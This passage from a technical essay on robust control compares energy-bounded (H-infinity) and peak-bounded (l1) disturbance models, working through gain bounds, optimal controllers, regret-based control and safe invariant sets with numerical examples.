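Putting such systems in series can make the gap as large as one likes. The energy gain of the chain is still 1, because every stage preserves energy. The peak gain is again the sum of the rises and falls of the step response. In continuous time, the output of a single all-pass stage jumps to −1 when a constant input of 1 begins and then climbs to +1, so the peak gain is 3. If the stages work on very different time scales, the output of the chain crosses between about −1 and +1 once for each stage, and each crossing adds nearly 2 to the peak gain. Two stages with time constants of 1 and 100 seconds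 have a peak gain of 4.86, against a limit of 5. Adding a third stage with a time constant of 10,000 seconds raises it to 6.71, against a limit of 7.

Systems with infinitely many state variables, such as those with vibrating strings or flowing heat, have no such limit. Apkarian and Noll (2022), in *Mixed L1/H∞-Synthesis for L∞-Stability*, point out that some of them have a finite energy gain but can turn a bounded disturbance into an unbounded output. But a finite peak gain always implies a finite energy gain.

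The number of inputs and outputs also affects how the two gains compare, because the energy norm sums over the channels while the peak norm takes the largest. A device that copies one signal to four outputs has a peak gain of 1 and an energy gain of 2. A device that adds four signals has a peak gain of 4 and an energy gain of 2. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) uses the Hankel singular values to prove that, with p inputs and m outputs, the peak gain lies between γ/√m and (2n + 1)√p γ.

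Boyd and Doyle concluded that controllers designed to minimise the energy gain "cannot have very large peak gains". Apkarian and Noll suspect that engineers took the two-sided bound to mean that minimising the peak gain adds little, and that the subject received less attention as a result. That interpretation is reasonable for a system with one or two state variables. With 20, the bound lets the two gains differ by a factor of up to 41, and *Examples of extreme cases in ℓ1 and H∞ optimization* (1995) constructs cases in which the two kinds of optimal controller differ considerably.

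### Computing the gains

The energy-to-peak gain is the easiest to compute, since it follows from the solution of one linear matrix equation. Doyle and colleagues describe a bisection search for the energy gain. Each step tests the eigenvalues of a matrix of size 2n to determine whether the gain is below a trial value, then halves the interval of possible values. The search stops when the interval is short enough.

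The peak gain has no closed formula in general. An engineer can add up |g(0)|, |g(1)|, |g(2)| and so on and stop after finitely many terms, but then has to know how much the omitted terms would add. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, bound this remainder by treating the omitted terms as the impulse response of another system with n state variables. The sum of their absolute values is at least that system's largest Hankel singular value and at most twice the sum of all its Hankel singular values. For the impulse response 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the first 100 terms add up to 9.99973, and the method places the remainder, which is actually 0.00027, between 0.00014 and 0.00028.

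The difference between the two limits shrinks steadily to zero as the number of terms grows, so the method can reach any accuracy. To find how many terms are needed, Balakrishnan and Boyd double the number until the limits are close enough, then search backwards by halving. The amount of computation depends on the system, since a slowly fading impulse response needs many terms. For the energy gain, the amount of computation depends only on n and the desired accuracy, and Balakrishnan and Boyd knew of no method for the peak gain with this property.

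Another approach finds an ellipsoid that the state can never leave while the disturbance stays within its peak bound. The largest output inside the ellipsoid is an upper limit on the peak gain. Abdelraouf, Immanuel and Feron (2022), in *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, found this limit fairly tight for a lightly damped system, at 4.63 against a true value of 4.31. For a system that combined time constants of 1 second and 0.01 seconds, the limit was 10.46, although the true peak gain is about 2.88. (They give 3.04 as the exact value, but the two exponentials in that impulse response have absolute areas of 1 and 2, so the peak gain cannot exceed 3.) They obtained much tighter limits by integrating the impulse response directly up to a chosen time and using an ellipsoid only for the rest. For the lightly damped system, switching at 20 seconds reduced the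 error to less than 0.003.

### The cost of substituting one set for the other

A designer who has facts about one bound and software for the other may want to replace the true disturbance set with a larger set of the other kind. Suppose the state of a system follows

x(t + 1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t),

starts at 0 and runs for 100 steps, and that no push exceeds 1. The worst disturbance is a constant push, and the final state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to almost exactly 10.

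The smallest energy ball that contains all these disturbances has radius √100, or 10. The energy-to-peak gain over 100 steps is √(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or 2.29, so a disturbance in the ball can drive the state to 22.9. That disturbance starts with tiny pushes and grows to a last push of 4.36. Its final 14 pushes exceed the true limit of 1, so more than half of the predicted harm comes from disturbances that cannot occur.

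With the energy gain alone, which is 10, the designer could rule out only states above 100.

Over 10,000 steps, the true worst state is still 10, but the smallest energy ball allows a state of 229.

The opposite substitution replaces an energy ball with a peak ball. Suppose the true set is the energy ball of radius 10, for which the worst state is 22.9. The smallest peak ball that contains it also has radius 10, but it allows a push of 10 at every step, which drives the state to 100. This estimate is 4.36 times too high. Here the factor hardly changes over longer runs, because it is the ratio of the l1 norm of the impulse response to its energy norm, and both have nearly reached their final values after 100 steps.

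The worst case under the peak bound can also be far from typical. If a coin toss decided the sign of each push of size 1, the final state would have a standard deviation of 2.29. It would reach 10 in either direction only if essentially all the recent pushes had the same sign. A steady wind or a biased sensor produces this pattern, so whether 10 is realistic depends on whether such a cause is present.

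## How do the optimal controllers differ?

### Energy bounds: a game with a price on the disturbance

To find the controller with the smallest energy gain, a designer picks a trial value γ and checks whether any controller keeps the gain at or below it. The gain is at most γ when the output energy minus γ² times the disturbance energy is never positive. This makes the problem a game in which the designer tries to make the difference small and an opponent, who chooses the disturbance, tries to make it large. The opponent can use any amount of energy, but each unit subtracts γ² from the difference.

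Suppose a boat's distance x from its intended track changes by a correction u and a push w at each step:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

and the output consists of both x and u, so the designer's cost at each step is x² + u². Suppose also that, with best play on both sides, the rest of the game is worth Px² from position x. After seeing u, the opponent picks the w that maximises P(x + u + w)² − γ²w². If P is larger than γ², a bigger push always pays for itself and the opponent can win any amount. If P is smaller, the best push is proportional to x + u. The designer then picks u to minimise the total, and P has to satisfy

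P = 1 + 1/(1/P + 1 − 1/γ²).

This is the Riccati equation of the game, and the best correction is u = −(P − 1)x.

When γ is very large, the penalty on pushing is so high that the opponent does almost nothing. P is then 1.62, and the controller, u = −0.62x, is the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator. At γ² = 3 the correction grows to −0.82x. At γ² = 2, P reaches 2, which equals γ², and for smaller γ the game has no finite value. The smallest possible energy gain is therefore √2, or 1.41, and u = −x attains it. Under this controller, each push moves the boat once, and the next correction cancels it exactly. The linear-quadratic regulator has a higher energy gain, 1.90, because it lets a steady push build up, but its average cost under white noise is 1.62 per step, compared with 2 for u = −x.

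With several state variables, P becomes a matrix and the search over γ uses bisection. A controller with only noisy measurements needs a second Riccati equation to estimate the state. A solution at level γ then exists only if both matrices are positive and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ². The resulting controller is linear and needs no more state variables than the plant and its weighting filters combined. If it can measure the whole state, it needs no memory. The argument for the boat holds even when u is not proportional to x, so no nonlinear controller can achieve a smaller energy gain there either.

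### Peak bounds: choosing the response first

The peak gain is a sum of absolute values, so the quadratic function Px² no longer describes the game. Designers of l1 controllers instead choose the closed loop's impulse response, then derive the controller from it.

The Youla parametrisation lets a designer optimise over closed-loop responses instead of controllers, as Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019) explain in *System Level Synthesis*. For a stable plant P with controller C, let S = 1/(1 + PC) be the response from a disturbance added at the plant's output to the total output. Setting Q = C/(1 + PC) gives S = 1 − PQ, so Q enters S linearly, whereas C enters it through a division. A controller stabilises the loop exactly when its Q is stable. An unstable plant needs a slightly longer formula. Hurák (2004), in *ℓ1 Optimal Control*, writes the general case as b − ax, where the plant fixes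 a and b, and the designer chooses the stable sequence x. Anderson and colleagues' own method chooses the responses of the state and the control action together. If the whole state is measurable, the only restriction is that these responses obey the plant's equations.

In the scalar case, the achievable responses are the stable ones that take prescribed values at the plant's unstable poles and zeros. These conditions are linear equations in the terms of the impulse response. Minimising the sum of the terms' absolute values subject to these equations is a linear program, since one can split each term into a positive and a negative part.

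### Vidyasagar's example

In his 1986 paper, Vidyasagar used the plant λ/(λ − 0.5), where λ is a delay of one step. In terms of steps, the plant's output is

y(k) = 2y(k − 1) − 2u(k − 1),

so without control it doubles at every step. A disturbance w adds to this output, and the controller sees only the total, z = y + w. With the usual negative feedback, u = −Cz.

Write the response of z to one unit pulse as S(λ) = s(0) + s(1)λ + s(2)λ² + …. It has to meet two conditions. S(0) = 1, because the plant's delay prevents any controller from affecting the output at the step when the pulse arrives. And S(0.5) = 0, or

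s(0) + s(1)/2 + s(2)/4 + … = 0,

because otherwise some of the doubling motion would remain and grow for ever.

For the energy gain, let B(λ) = (λ − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5λ), an all-pass system like those in the previous section. S has to be zero at 0.5, so it equals B times some stable F, with F(0) = 1/B(0) = −2. The magnitude of a stable transfer function somewhere on the unit circle is at least its magnitude at the centre, so |F|, and hence |S|, reaches at least 2 on the circle. The constant F = −2 attains this bound and corresponds to the constant controller C = −0.75. S then doubles the amplitude of a sinusoid of any frequency. Its response to a unit pulse is 1, −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on, and the absolute values add up to 4.

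Since s(0) must be 1, the remaining terms must contribute −1 to the second condition. The peak gain is smallest when s(1) alone contributes this, because its weight, 1/2, is the largest among them. Setting s(1) to −2 and the later terms to zero gives S = 1 − 2λ, with a peak gain of 3. The controller is C = −1, which brings the output to zero after two steps. Its energy gain is also 3, which it reaches for a disturbance that alternates in sign.

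The l1 controller passes on a constant disturbance with a factor of 1 and an alternating one with a factor of 3. The H-infinity controller passes on a constant disturbance with a factor of 2, so even when disturbances are measured by energy, it is better only if the disturbance changes fast enough. Under a peak bound of 1, the worst disturbance for the H-infinity controller is a long push in one direction followed by a single push in the other, which drives the output to 4. The same sequence drives the output to 3 under the l1 controller.

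### Duality and finite responses

Duality provides a certificate that no controller can do better than 3. Multiply the first condition by 3 and the second by −2, and add them. The result is

s(0) − s(1) − s(2)/2 − s(3)/4 − … = 3.

No coefficient on the left exceeds 1 in size, so the absolute values of the s(k) must add up to at least 3. The sum can equal 3 only if every s(k) whose coefficient is smaller than 1 in size is zero, which means that every term after s(1) is zero.

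The same argument works in general. The original linear program has infinitely many variables, one for each step, but only a few equations, so its dual has only a few variables, the multipliers, and one constraint for each step. Each multiplier scales a sequence that fades to zero, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, so beyond some step every coefficient is below the maximum and the optimal response must be zero from there on. Hurák proves this and gives a different way to compute the controller that avoids finding the plant's zeros.

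The argument fails when the plant has a pole or zero on the boundary between stable and unstable, because the corresponding sequence, such as 1, 1, 1, …, never fades. This case matters in practice because, as Hurák notes, every position-control problem has such a pole. H-infinity design also has difficulties here, but its controllers can still come arbitrarily close to the ideal value. Hurák reports that Vidyasagar found no such guarantee for l1 design, where the best value that a sequence of controllers approaches can be strictly worse than the theoretical minimum. Most papers on l1 control leave this case out.

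Finite responses are also not guaranteed when there are more outputs to regulate than control signals. The linear program then has infinitely many conditions, so designers solve truncated versions of it. Allowing only finitely many nonzero terms in the response gives an upper bound on the optimum, and imposing only finitely many of the conditions gives a lower bound.

### When the two designs agree

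If a stable plant has one unstable zero, at λ = a, and no unstable poles, the two optimal designs are the same. (A one-step delay counts as a zero at λ = 0.) With a weighting filter W, the only condition on the weighted response Φ = WS is Φ(a) = W(a). The smallest response under either norm is a single pulse of size W(a), so both optima equal |W(a)|. For the filter 0.1/(1 − 0.9λ) from the section on disturbance sets and a zero at 0.5, the optimum is 0.18, compared with 1 if the controller does nothing. For the boat, the correction u = −x also minimises both the peak gain and the energy gain.

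Two conditions are enough to make the designs differ. The largest gap among the examples here comes from *A Note on the Order of Optimal Compensators* (Meyer and Boyd, 1986), which considers first-order plants with an unstable pole and an unstable zero close together. The conditions for these plants are S(1 − ε) = 0 and S(1 − 2ε) = 1. The steps used for Vidyasagar's example also solve this one, and the table gives the results for ε = 0.1.

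| Plant and controller | Energy gain | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vidyasagar's plant, H-infinity controller | 2 | 4 |
| Vidyasagar's plant, l1 controller | 3 | 3 |
| Meyer and Boyd's plant, H-infinity controller | 2.80 | 7.84 |
| Meyer and Boyd's plant, l1 controller | 5.45 | 5.45 |

As ε shrinks, the best energy gain approaches 3 and the best peak gain 5.83, while the H-infinity controller's peak gain approaches 9.

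The l1 controller's energy gain is at most 2n + 1 times the best possible, where n is the dimension of the loop with the H-infinity controller. The l1 controller's energy gain is no larger than its peak gain, which is no larger than the H-infinity controller's peak gain. By Boyd and Doyle's inequality, the H-infinity controller's peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times its energy gain, which is the best possible. For the plant in the table, n is 1, so the bound is 8.4, and the l1 controller's energy gain is 5.45.

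In *Examples of extreme cases in l1 and H∞ optimization*, Venkatesh and Dahleh (1993) looked for such differences in the response S by comparing the two kinds of solution frequency by frequency. The later journal version concludes that minimising either norm is not necessarily good for the other. However, according to Hurák's survey, every controller that minimises the weighted energy gain also minimises the peak gain for some other weight, at least for a certain class of problems, but some controllers that minimise the peak gain do not minimise the energy gain for any weight.

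### Order, memory and uniqueness

The order of a controller is the number of state variables it has to store. Meyer and Boyd give 2n + 1 as an upper bound on the order of H-infinity and linear-quadratic-Gaussian controllers for a plant of order n. Their example shows that l1 controllers have no such bound. When ε is small, the optimal response is a pulse at step 0 and another at about step 0.88/ε, with zeros between them. The controller has to store the first pulse until the second is due, so its order grows without limit as ε shrinks, although the plant always has order 1. The H-infinity controller for the same plant is a constant.

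Meyer and Boyd add that, in their numerical experience, controllers of reasonable order usually come close to the optimum, so an engineer would have little reason to build a hundredth-order controller to gain the last percent. Hurák notes that if the order is restricted, it also helps to give up the finite response. Halpern found that a controller that lets the output decay at a well-chosen rate can achieve a smaller peak gain than one of the same order that forces the output to zero in finite time.

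Measuring the whole state doesn't cure the problem. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991), in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic*, studied a family of third-order plants with a parameter κ. Apart from one step of delay, the response has to start with 1 and contain the factor 1 − 2.5λ + κλ². For κ above 3.5 the best response is this factor itself, and a static controller, one that multiplies the current state by fixed numbers, achieves it. At κ = 3.5 exactly, two responses tie:

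1, −2.5, 3.5, with absolute values adding up to 7;
1, −1.1, 0, 4.9, with absolute values adding up to 7.

A static controller produces the first response, and a first-order controller produces the second. Any weighted average of the two responses also has a peak gain of 7, so the optimum is not unique. Meyer (1988), in *Two properties of l1-optimal controllers*, had already found a plant with a continuous family of optimal controllers.

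Once κ falls below 3.5, static control is no longer optimal. At κ = 1.51 the best response is 1, −1.49, nine zeros and then 0.58, which requires a controller of order 9. Its peak gain is 3.07, compared with 5.01 for the earlier static controller. As κ falls towards 1.5, the last pulse comes later and later and the controller's order grows without bound. When κ passes 1.5, one of the unstable zeros becomes stable, the optimal controller is static again and the best peak gain drops abruptly from 3 to 2.5.

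The optimal controller can be dynamic even when the design penalizes control effort. With κ = 2, the optimal controller for the output alone has a peak gain of 4.21, but its gain from disturbance to control signal is 64. When Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh added the control signal, multiplied by 0.1, as a second output, the optimum rose only to 4.27, and the optimal controller was of second order.

### What nonlinear controllers add

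The memory is a consequence of requiring the controller to be linear. If the controller can see the whole state, the past matters only through that state. Suppose a dynamic controller keeps the output within bounds from some set of states. Then each state in the set has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance does, and a static rule can use that action. The rule is usually not linear. Shamma used this idea to show that a continuous static controller exists whenever the linear l1 problem has any kind of solution, as Lu and Doyle (1995) summarise in *Attenuation of Persistent L∞-Bounded Disturbances for Nonlinear Systems*. Shamma (1994), in *Construction of nonlinear feedback for l1-optimal control*, then gave a procedure for building one from a series of linear programs. Mirkin, Rivlin and Rotstein (2003), in *On Static Feedback for the L1 and Other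 Optimal Control Problems*, reached the same result by elementary means, starting from a problem in active vision.

Less is known when the controller lacks access to the whole state. Lucic and Miller (1995) showed in *Low order nonlinear controllers for the rejection of persistent bounded disturbances* that, for a class of discrete-time plants and under a technical assumption, a low-order nonlinear controller can match the performance of any given linear one.

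Stoorvogel (1995) proved in *Nonlinear L1 optimal controllers for linear systems* that a nonlinear controller can also do strictly better than every linear one. Such a controller can't be smooth near the resting state. If it were, the loop would behave like a linear one under very small disturbances, and that linear loop's gain would be no larger than the nonlinear loop's. The improvement therefore has to come from corners or switches in the control law. According to Hurák's survey, letting a linear controller vary over time offers no improvement.

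### Mixed designs and a shortcut

A designer may care about both gains, for instance when the specification limits a peak but the model's errors are easier to bound in terms of frequency. For Vidyasagar's plant, some controllers fall between the two extremes. The constant −0.875 has an energy gain of 2.4 and a peak gain of 3.33. A first-order controller with the response 1, −1.8, −0.4 has an energy gain of 2.43 and a peak gain of 3.2. Its peak gain is 7 percent higher than the l1 controller's, and its energy gain is 19 percent lower.

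Sznaier and Blanchini (1994), in *Mixed L1/H∞ suboptimal controllers for continuous-time systems*, gave a systematic method for such compromises. It minimises the worst output peak under bounded disturbances while keeping the energy gain of some chosen response below a limit. Each step solves a finite convex optimisation and then a standard H-infinity problem. Hurák describes a related method by Elia and Dahleh that minimises the squared l1 norm of the first N terms of the response plus the energy of the rest. As N increases, the design moves from H2 towards l1, and every stage produces a usable controller.

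In 1994, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a quicker way to get small peak gains. They minimised the "star norm", an upper limit on the peak gain that comes from an ellipsoid of the kind described in the previous section. Their method uses linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently, and avoids the long responses of the linear program. But minimising the upper limit need not make the peak gain small, because the limit can be loose. *Does star norm capture l1 norm?* (Venkatesh and Dahleh, 1995) gives examples in which minimising the star norm produces controllers that do not reject peaks well. The star norm still gives a valid guarantee, so it is sensible to design with it and then compute the true peak gain of the result.

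### A motor with a fiftieth-order controller

Jayasuriya, Sobhani and Zentgraf (1991), in *A Comparison of Frequency Domain Design and l1-Optimal Control*, tested how much complexity l1 design costs in one application, speed control of a DC motor. The controller had to keep one state of the motor, the control signal and the control signal's rate of change within 1 unit, for as large a bounded disturbance as possible. Pearson and Bamieh had already applied l1 optimisation to this problem, using responses described by polynomials of increasing degree:

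| Degree of the polynomials | Largest disturbance tolerated |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 2.15 |
| 40 | 2.92 |
| 60 | 3.00 |

Jayasuriya and colleagues estimated that the l1 calculation needs a controller of about order 50 to tolerate a disturbance of 3.00. They instead shaped the frequency response by hand. Their first controller, of order 1, also tolerated 3.00, but it was impractical because its gain did not fall off at high frequencies. Their second, also of order 1, fixed this problem and tolerated 2.84. The l1 calculation needs an order of at least 30 to tolerate the same disturbance.

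The comparison shows that the standard computation can miss a simple solution when one exists. The first hand-made design used a single state variable and reached the same value as the l1 optimum. The high order must therefore have come from approximating continuous-time responses with long polynomials, and it doesn't show that good peak rejection requires complicated controllers. The comparison provides little evidence about H-infinity control, because the competing method was classical loop shaping aimed directly at the same peak limits.

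### Regret against a planner who knows the disturbance

Both designs minimise a controller's worst absolute cost, which may come from disturbances under which every controller does badly. In *Regret-Optimal Estimation and Control*, Goel and Hassibi (2023) instead minimise the largest regret per unit of disturbance energy. Regret is the controller's cost minus the cost, for the same disturbance, of a planner who knows the whole disturbance in advance. They use the same set of disturbances as H-infinity control and solve the problem with tools from that theory.

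We can work out the regret-optimal controller for the boat by hand. The table gives the cost per unit of disturbance energy for a constant push, a push that alternates at every step, and white noise. The last column gives the largest regret over all disturbances.

| Controller | Constant | Alternating | White noise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 3.62 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 2.62 |
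| H-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Regret-optimal | 2.37 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Planner with foresight | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |

The H-infinity controller has the same cost under an alternating push as under a constant one, although the planner's results show that an alternating push is much easier to handle. The regret-optimal controller has a higher cost than the H-infinity controller under the constant push and a lower cost under the alternating one. Its average cost under white noise lies between those of the other two controllers. It needs to store its last correction and the last position, even though it measures the whole state.

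In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019), Agarwal, Bullins, Hazan, Kakade and Singh instead assumed a bound on the disturbance at each step. Their controller calculates recent disturbances from the observed states and adds a weighted sum of them to a fixed stabilising feedback. As in the Youla parametrisation, the state and the control depend linearly on the weights, so the cost is convex in the weights. The controller adjusts the weights by gradient descent while it runs. Its total regret over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

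Under this guarantee, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero over time, which the energy-based guarantee does not ensure. If each push on the boat is at most 1, the energy over T steps is at most T, and the regret-optimal controller guarantees only that total regret is at most 1.37T, or 1.37 per step. But Agarwal and colleagues measure regret against a weaker benchmark, the best fixed linear feedback chosen in hindsight. Unlike Goel and Hassibi's planner, it can't prepare for a particular gust at a particular moment. Learning helps when the disturbance has a lasting pattern, such as a steady current. Without such a pattern, the best fixed feedback may itself do much worse than the planner, so a small regret against it guarantees little.

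A per-step bound can also tighten the bound on regret relative to the stronger planner. Didier, Sieber and Zeilinger (2022), in *A System Level Approach to Regret Optimal Control*, design the closed-loop responses directly, as Anderson and colleagues do, and assume that each disturbance lies in a known ellipsoid. This gives a smaller regret bound than total energy alone. Finding the exact worst case over all combinations of bounded disturbances is hard, so they solve a convex approximation, whose regret bound is at most π/2 times the optimal one.

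## How does each bound deal with limits that must never be crossed?

A small gain keeps the output small when a system starts at rest. A safety engineer usually needs to know, more specifically, which states the disturbance can force the system into (the reachable set) and from which starting points the controller can keep it within a fixed limit. How easy the reachable set is to compute depends heavily on whether the bound applies to the disturbance's total energy or to its size at each step.

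### Where the system could be now

A ship's crew knows the heading only through an imperfect compass. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked which states remain possible after a series of such measurements when the starting state, the disturbances and the measurement errors are unknown but limited. They found the exact answer for a single energy limit on the weighted sum of the squares of all three.

Suppose the heading error x and the compass error v, in degrees, satisfy x² + v² ≤ 2, and the compass shows y = x + v. Substituting v = y − x and completing the square gives

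(x − y/2)² ≤ 1 − y²/4.

If the reading is 0, the heading error x can be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the reading is 1, x can be anywhere from −0.37 to 1.37, and if the reading is 2, x must be 1.

With several state variables, the interval becomes an ellipsoid. Its centre follows the equations of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. Its shape comes from a Riccati equation that an engineer can solve before any measurements arrive. Its size depends on the measurements. Any gap between a reading and its forecast must come from a disturbance or measurement error, which uses up some of the allowed energy and leaves less to move the state elsewhere.

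The set of possible current states is an ellipsoid because the histories that satisfy the energy limit form an ellipsoid in the space of all histories. The measurements restrict these histories to a flat slice of that ellipsoid. The slice is also an ellipsoid, and so is its projection onto the current state.

Bertsekas and Rhodes thought the energy limit was of little practical use and called separate limits at each instant "far more natural". If |x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1 in the compass example, a reading of 1 means that x lies between 0 and 1. With several state variables, the exact set of possible states is convex, but in general no finite list of numbers describes it. Bertsekas and Rhodes therefore enclosed the separate limits in one energy limit and used the resulting ellipsoid. In the compass example, x² + v² ≤ 2 is such a limit, and its boundary is the smallest circle around the square |x|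 ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1. For a reading of 1, this limit gives an interval 73 percent wider than the exact one, but for readings of 0 and 2 it gives the exact answer.

### What the enclosure loses

If no push exceeds 1 in size, then a weighted sum of the squares of the pushes is also at most 1, provided the weights are positive and add up to 1. Bertsekas and Rhodes use this bound on the sum as their energy limit. Because it limits only the sum, one push can exceed 1 if the others are small enough. A push with weight a can reach 1/√a if all the others are zero. With equal weights over T steps, that maximum is √T, as in the section on disturbance sets.

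Unequal weights can do much better. For the system x(t + 1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), the true worst state after a long run of pushes of at most 1 is 10, but equal weights over 100 steps gave 22.9. Now give the latest push a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081 and so on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the worst state is the sum of each squared impulse-response term divided by its weight:

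1/0.1 + 0.81/0.09 + 0.81²/0.081 + … = 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

The enclosure therefore gives a bound of exactly 10, which is the true limit. But these weights suit only this variable. If the system has a second state variable that records the latest push, the same weights allow it to reach 1/√0.1, or 3.16, although its true limit is 1. Weights that start at 0.15 and shrink by 15 percent per step lower the second bound to 2.58 but raise the first to 11.9, so no single set of weights is best for both variables.

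For a system that doesn't change over time, Bertsekas and Rhodes use weights that shrink at a constant rate, so the designer chooses only two constants. The estimator then settles into a fixed filter. Schweppe's earlier estimator does not, because its gain depends on the measurements, and the ship's computer would have to recalculate it during the voyage. With matching parameters, both methods give the same ellipsoids. Bertsekas and Rhodes write that how closely these ellipsoids fit the true set is "a very difficult question to answer in general".

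### Keeping the state inside a limit

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, worked backwards from the limits to find the states from which a controller can enforce them. The permitted region may change from step to step, and they call the sequence of regions a target tube. At each step they keep only the permitted states from which some control action guarantees that the next state will be inside the region already computed for the next step.

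Suppose that a ship is in a channel and suction from the banks makes its offset x from the centre line grow by a fifth at each step:

x(t + 1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The rudder can supply a correction u of at most 2 in either direction, no push w exceeds 1, and the ship runs aground if |x| exceeds 10. To be sure of |x| ≤ 10 at the next step, the crew must keep |1.2x + u| ≤ 9, which is possible only if |x| is at most 11/1.2, or about 9.17. To be sure for the next two steps, they need |x| ≤ 8.47, and for the next three, |x| ≤ 7.89. As the number of steps grows, this limit on |x| converges to 5.

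The channel extends 10 units to each side, but only the inner half, from −5 to 5, is safe. This interval is an invariant set, meaning that from any offset in it, some correction keeps the ship inside the interval no matter what the next push is, so the crew can keep it there forever. From an offset of 5.1, a constant push of 1 puts the ship aground after 22 steps, even with the rudder hard over the whole time.

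If the pushes instead have a total energy norm of at most ρ, the early pushes have the most effect because the suction has more time to amplify them. The safe offsets are up to 10 − 1.51ρ, where 1.51 is the square root of 1/1.2² + 1/1.2⁴ + 1/1.2⁶ + …. This formula holds up to ρ = 5.5. Above that, no offset is safe, because the pushes can drive the ship aground even from the centre line.

| Bound on the pushes | Largest safe offset |
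|---|---|
| no pushes at all | 10 |
| energy norm at most 1 | 8.49 |
| energy norm at most 3 | 5.48 |
| energy norm at most 5 | 2.46 |
| energy norm at most 6 | none |
| each push at most 1, for ever | 5 |

If the crew expects one or two gusts with a known total energy, the energy bound lets them use more of the channel. They can also move further out as the gusts use up that energy, provided they keep track of what remains, which they can do by comparing each new offset with the one they expected. The energy bound is useless here for steady wind. Pushes of 1 over more than 30 steps have an energy norm above 5.5, so an energy ball large enough to contain them leaves no safe offset.

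For a linear system whose limits are polyhedra (shapes with flat faces), Bertsekas and Rhodes compute the regions of safe states exactly. For other shapes, they use ellipsoids that fit inside those regions, which leads to linear control laws but may exclude some safe states. When the controller has only imperfect measurements, their conditions are sufficient but no longer necessary, so a limit may be enforceable even when the conditions aren't met.

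### Tubes around a plan

Predictive control plans actions over the next several steps, applies the first, then plans again from the new state. In its tube-based form, the controller plans as if there were no disturbance and keeps the real state inside a tube around the plan. The plan must stay within a region smaller than the permitted one by the width of the tube.

For the ship in the channel, let z be the planned offset, v the planned correction and e = x − z the deviation from the plan. If the autopilot applies u = v − 1.2e, the deviation at the next step equals the latest push, so it never exceeds 1. Correcting it takes up to 1.2 units of rudder, which leaves 0.8 for the plan. The planned offset must stay within 9 of the centre line, and 0.8 units of correction can keep it there indefinitely if it starts at 4 or less. Adding the maximum deviation of 1 gives a safe range of 5, the same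 range that the backward calculation found.

When there are several state variables, a tube usually makes the plan somewhat more cautious than necessary, because engineers choose a simple shape for the tube that includes deviations that cannot occur. The advantage is that most of the work happens before the voyage. During the voyage, the computer only has to plan one disturbance-free path.

Under an energy bound, the half-width of the tube is the energy-to-peak gain from disturbance to deviation times the bound on the disturbance's energy norm. Using the energy gain instead can make the tube much wider than necessary.

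### Nonlinear systems

The same idea works when the system isn't linear, although a single gain may then no longer describe it. Take the continuous-time system

x′ = −x³ + w.

If |w| never exceeds 1, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, because at x = 1 the rate of change is w − 1, which is never positive. If |w| never exceeds M, the same argument gives the interval up to the cube root of M. A disturbance of 8 therefore moves the state only twice as far as a disturbance of 1, whereas a disturbance of 0.001 moves it to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the disturbance. For this reason, Lu and Doyle fix the size of the disturbance in advance and ask whether the output stays within a fixed limit, rather than trying to minimise a ratio.

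To keep the output within its limit, designers first find the states in which it is within that limit for every permitted disturbance. Among these, they look for a closed set that contains the resting state and that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. At every point on the set's boundary, the system's velocity must point inwards or along the boundary under every permitted disturbance. If the system has a controller, each boundary point needs at least one control action that meets this condition against all of those disturbances.

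If a static state-feedback controller solves the problem, such a set exists. Conversely, if such a set is compact and has a sufficiently regular boundary, Lu and Doyle can construct a continuous controller, but only after relaxing the requirement by an arbitrarily small amount.

In discrete time, the computation repeats the deletion step from the channel example. Continuous time is harder because the sets left after each deletion need not be closed, and the final result need not be the largest invariant set. To check a given closed loop, Lu and Doyle approximate it in discrete time with shorter and shorter steps. They prove that the invariant sets of these approximations lead, in the limit, to a valid set for the original system. The method still requires representing sets in the whole state space, which is hard with many state variables.

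### A price on energy or a fixed budget

The H-infinity game in the previous section penalizes each unit of disturbance energy by γ², whereas a hard limit caps the total energy. If the system starts at rest, both versions lead to the same controller. Otherwise they differ, because the opponent's pushes in the penalized game grow in proportion to the state, and far from the track this requires more energy than a hard limit allows.

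The boat from that section follows x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) and has a cost of x² + u² at each step. For any price λ of at least 2, the controller from the priced game guarantees that the total cost is at most

P(λ) x² + λb,

where b is the energy budget and P(λ) is the solution of the Riccati equation with γ² = λ. A higher price lowers the first term and raises the second. The designer chooses the λ that gives the smallest total, which depends on how far out the boat is. With a budget of 1, the best corrections are as follows.

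| Distance from the track | Best correction per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| up to 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| limit at very large distances | 0.62 |

The first line is the H-infinity controller and the last is the linear-quadratic regulator. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings proved in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* that this pattern holds in general. The linear H-infinity controller is optimal in a region around zero. Outside that region, the optimal controller is nonlinear and approaches the linear-quadratic regulator as the distance from zero grows. So when the energy budget is fixed, the optimal controller is nonlinear even for a linear system with a quadratic cost.

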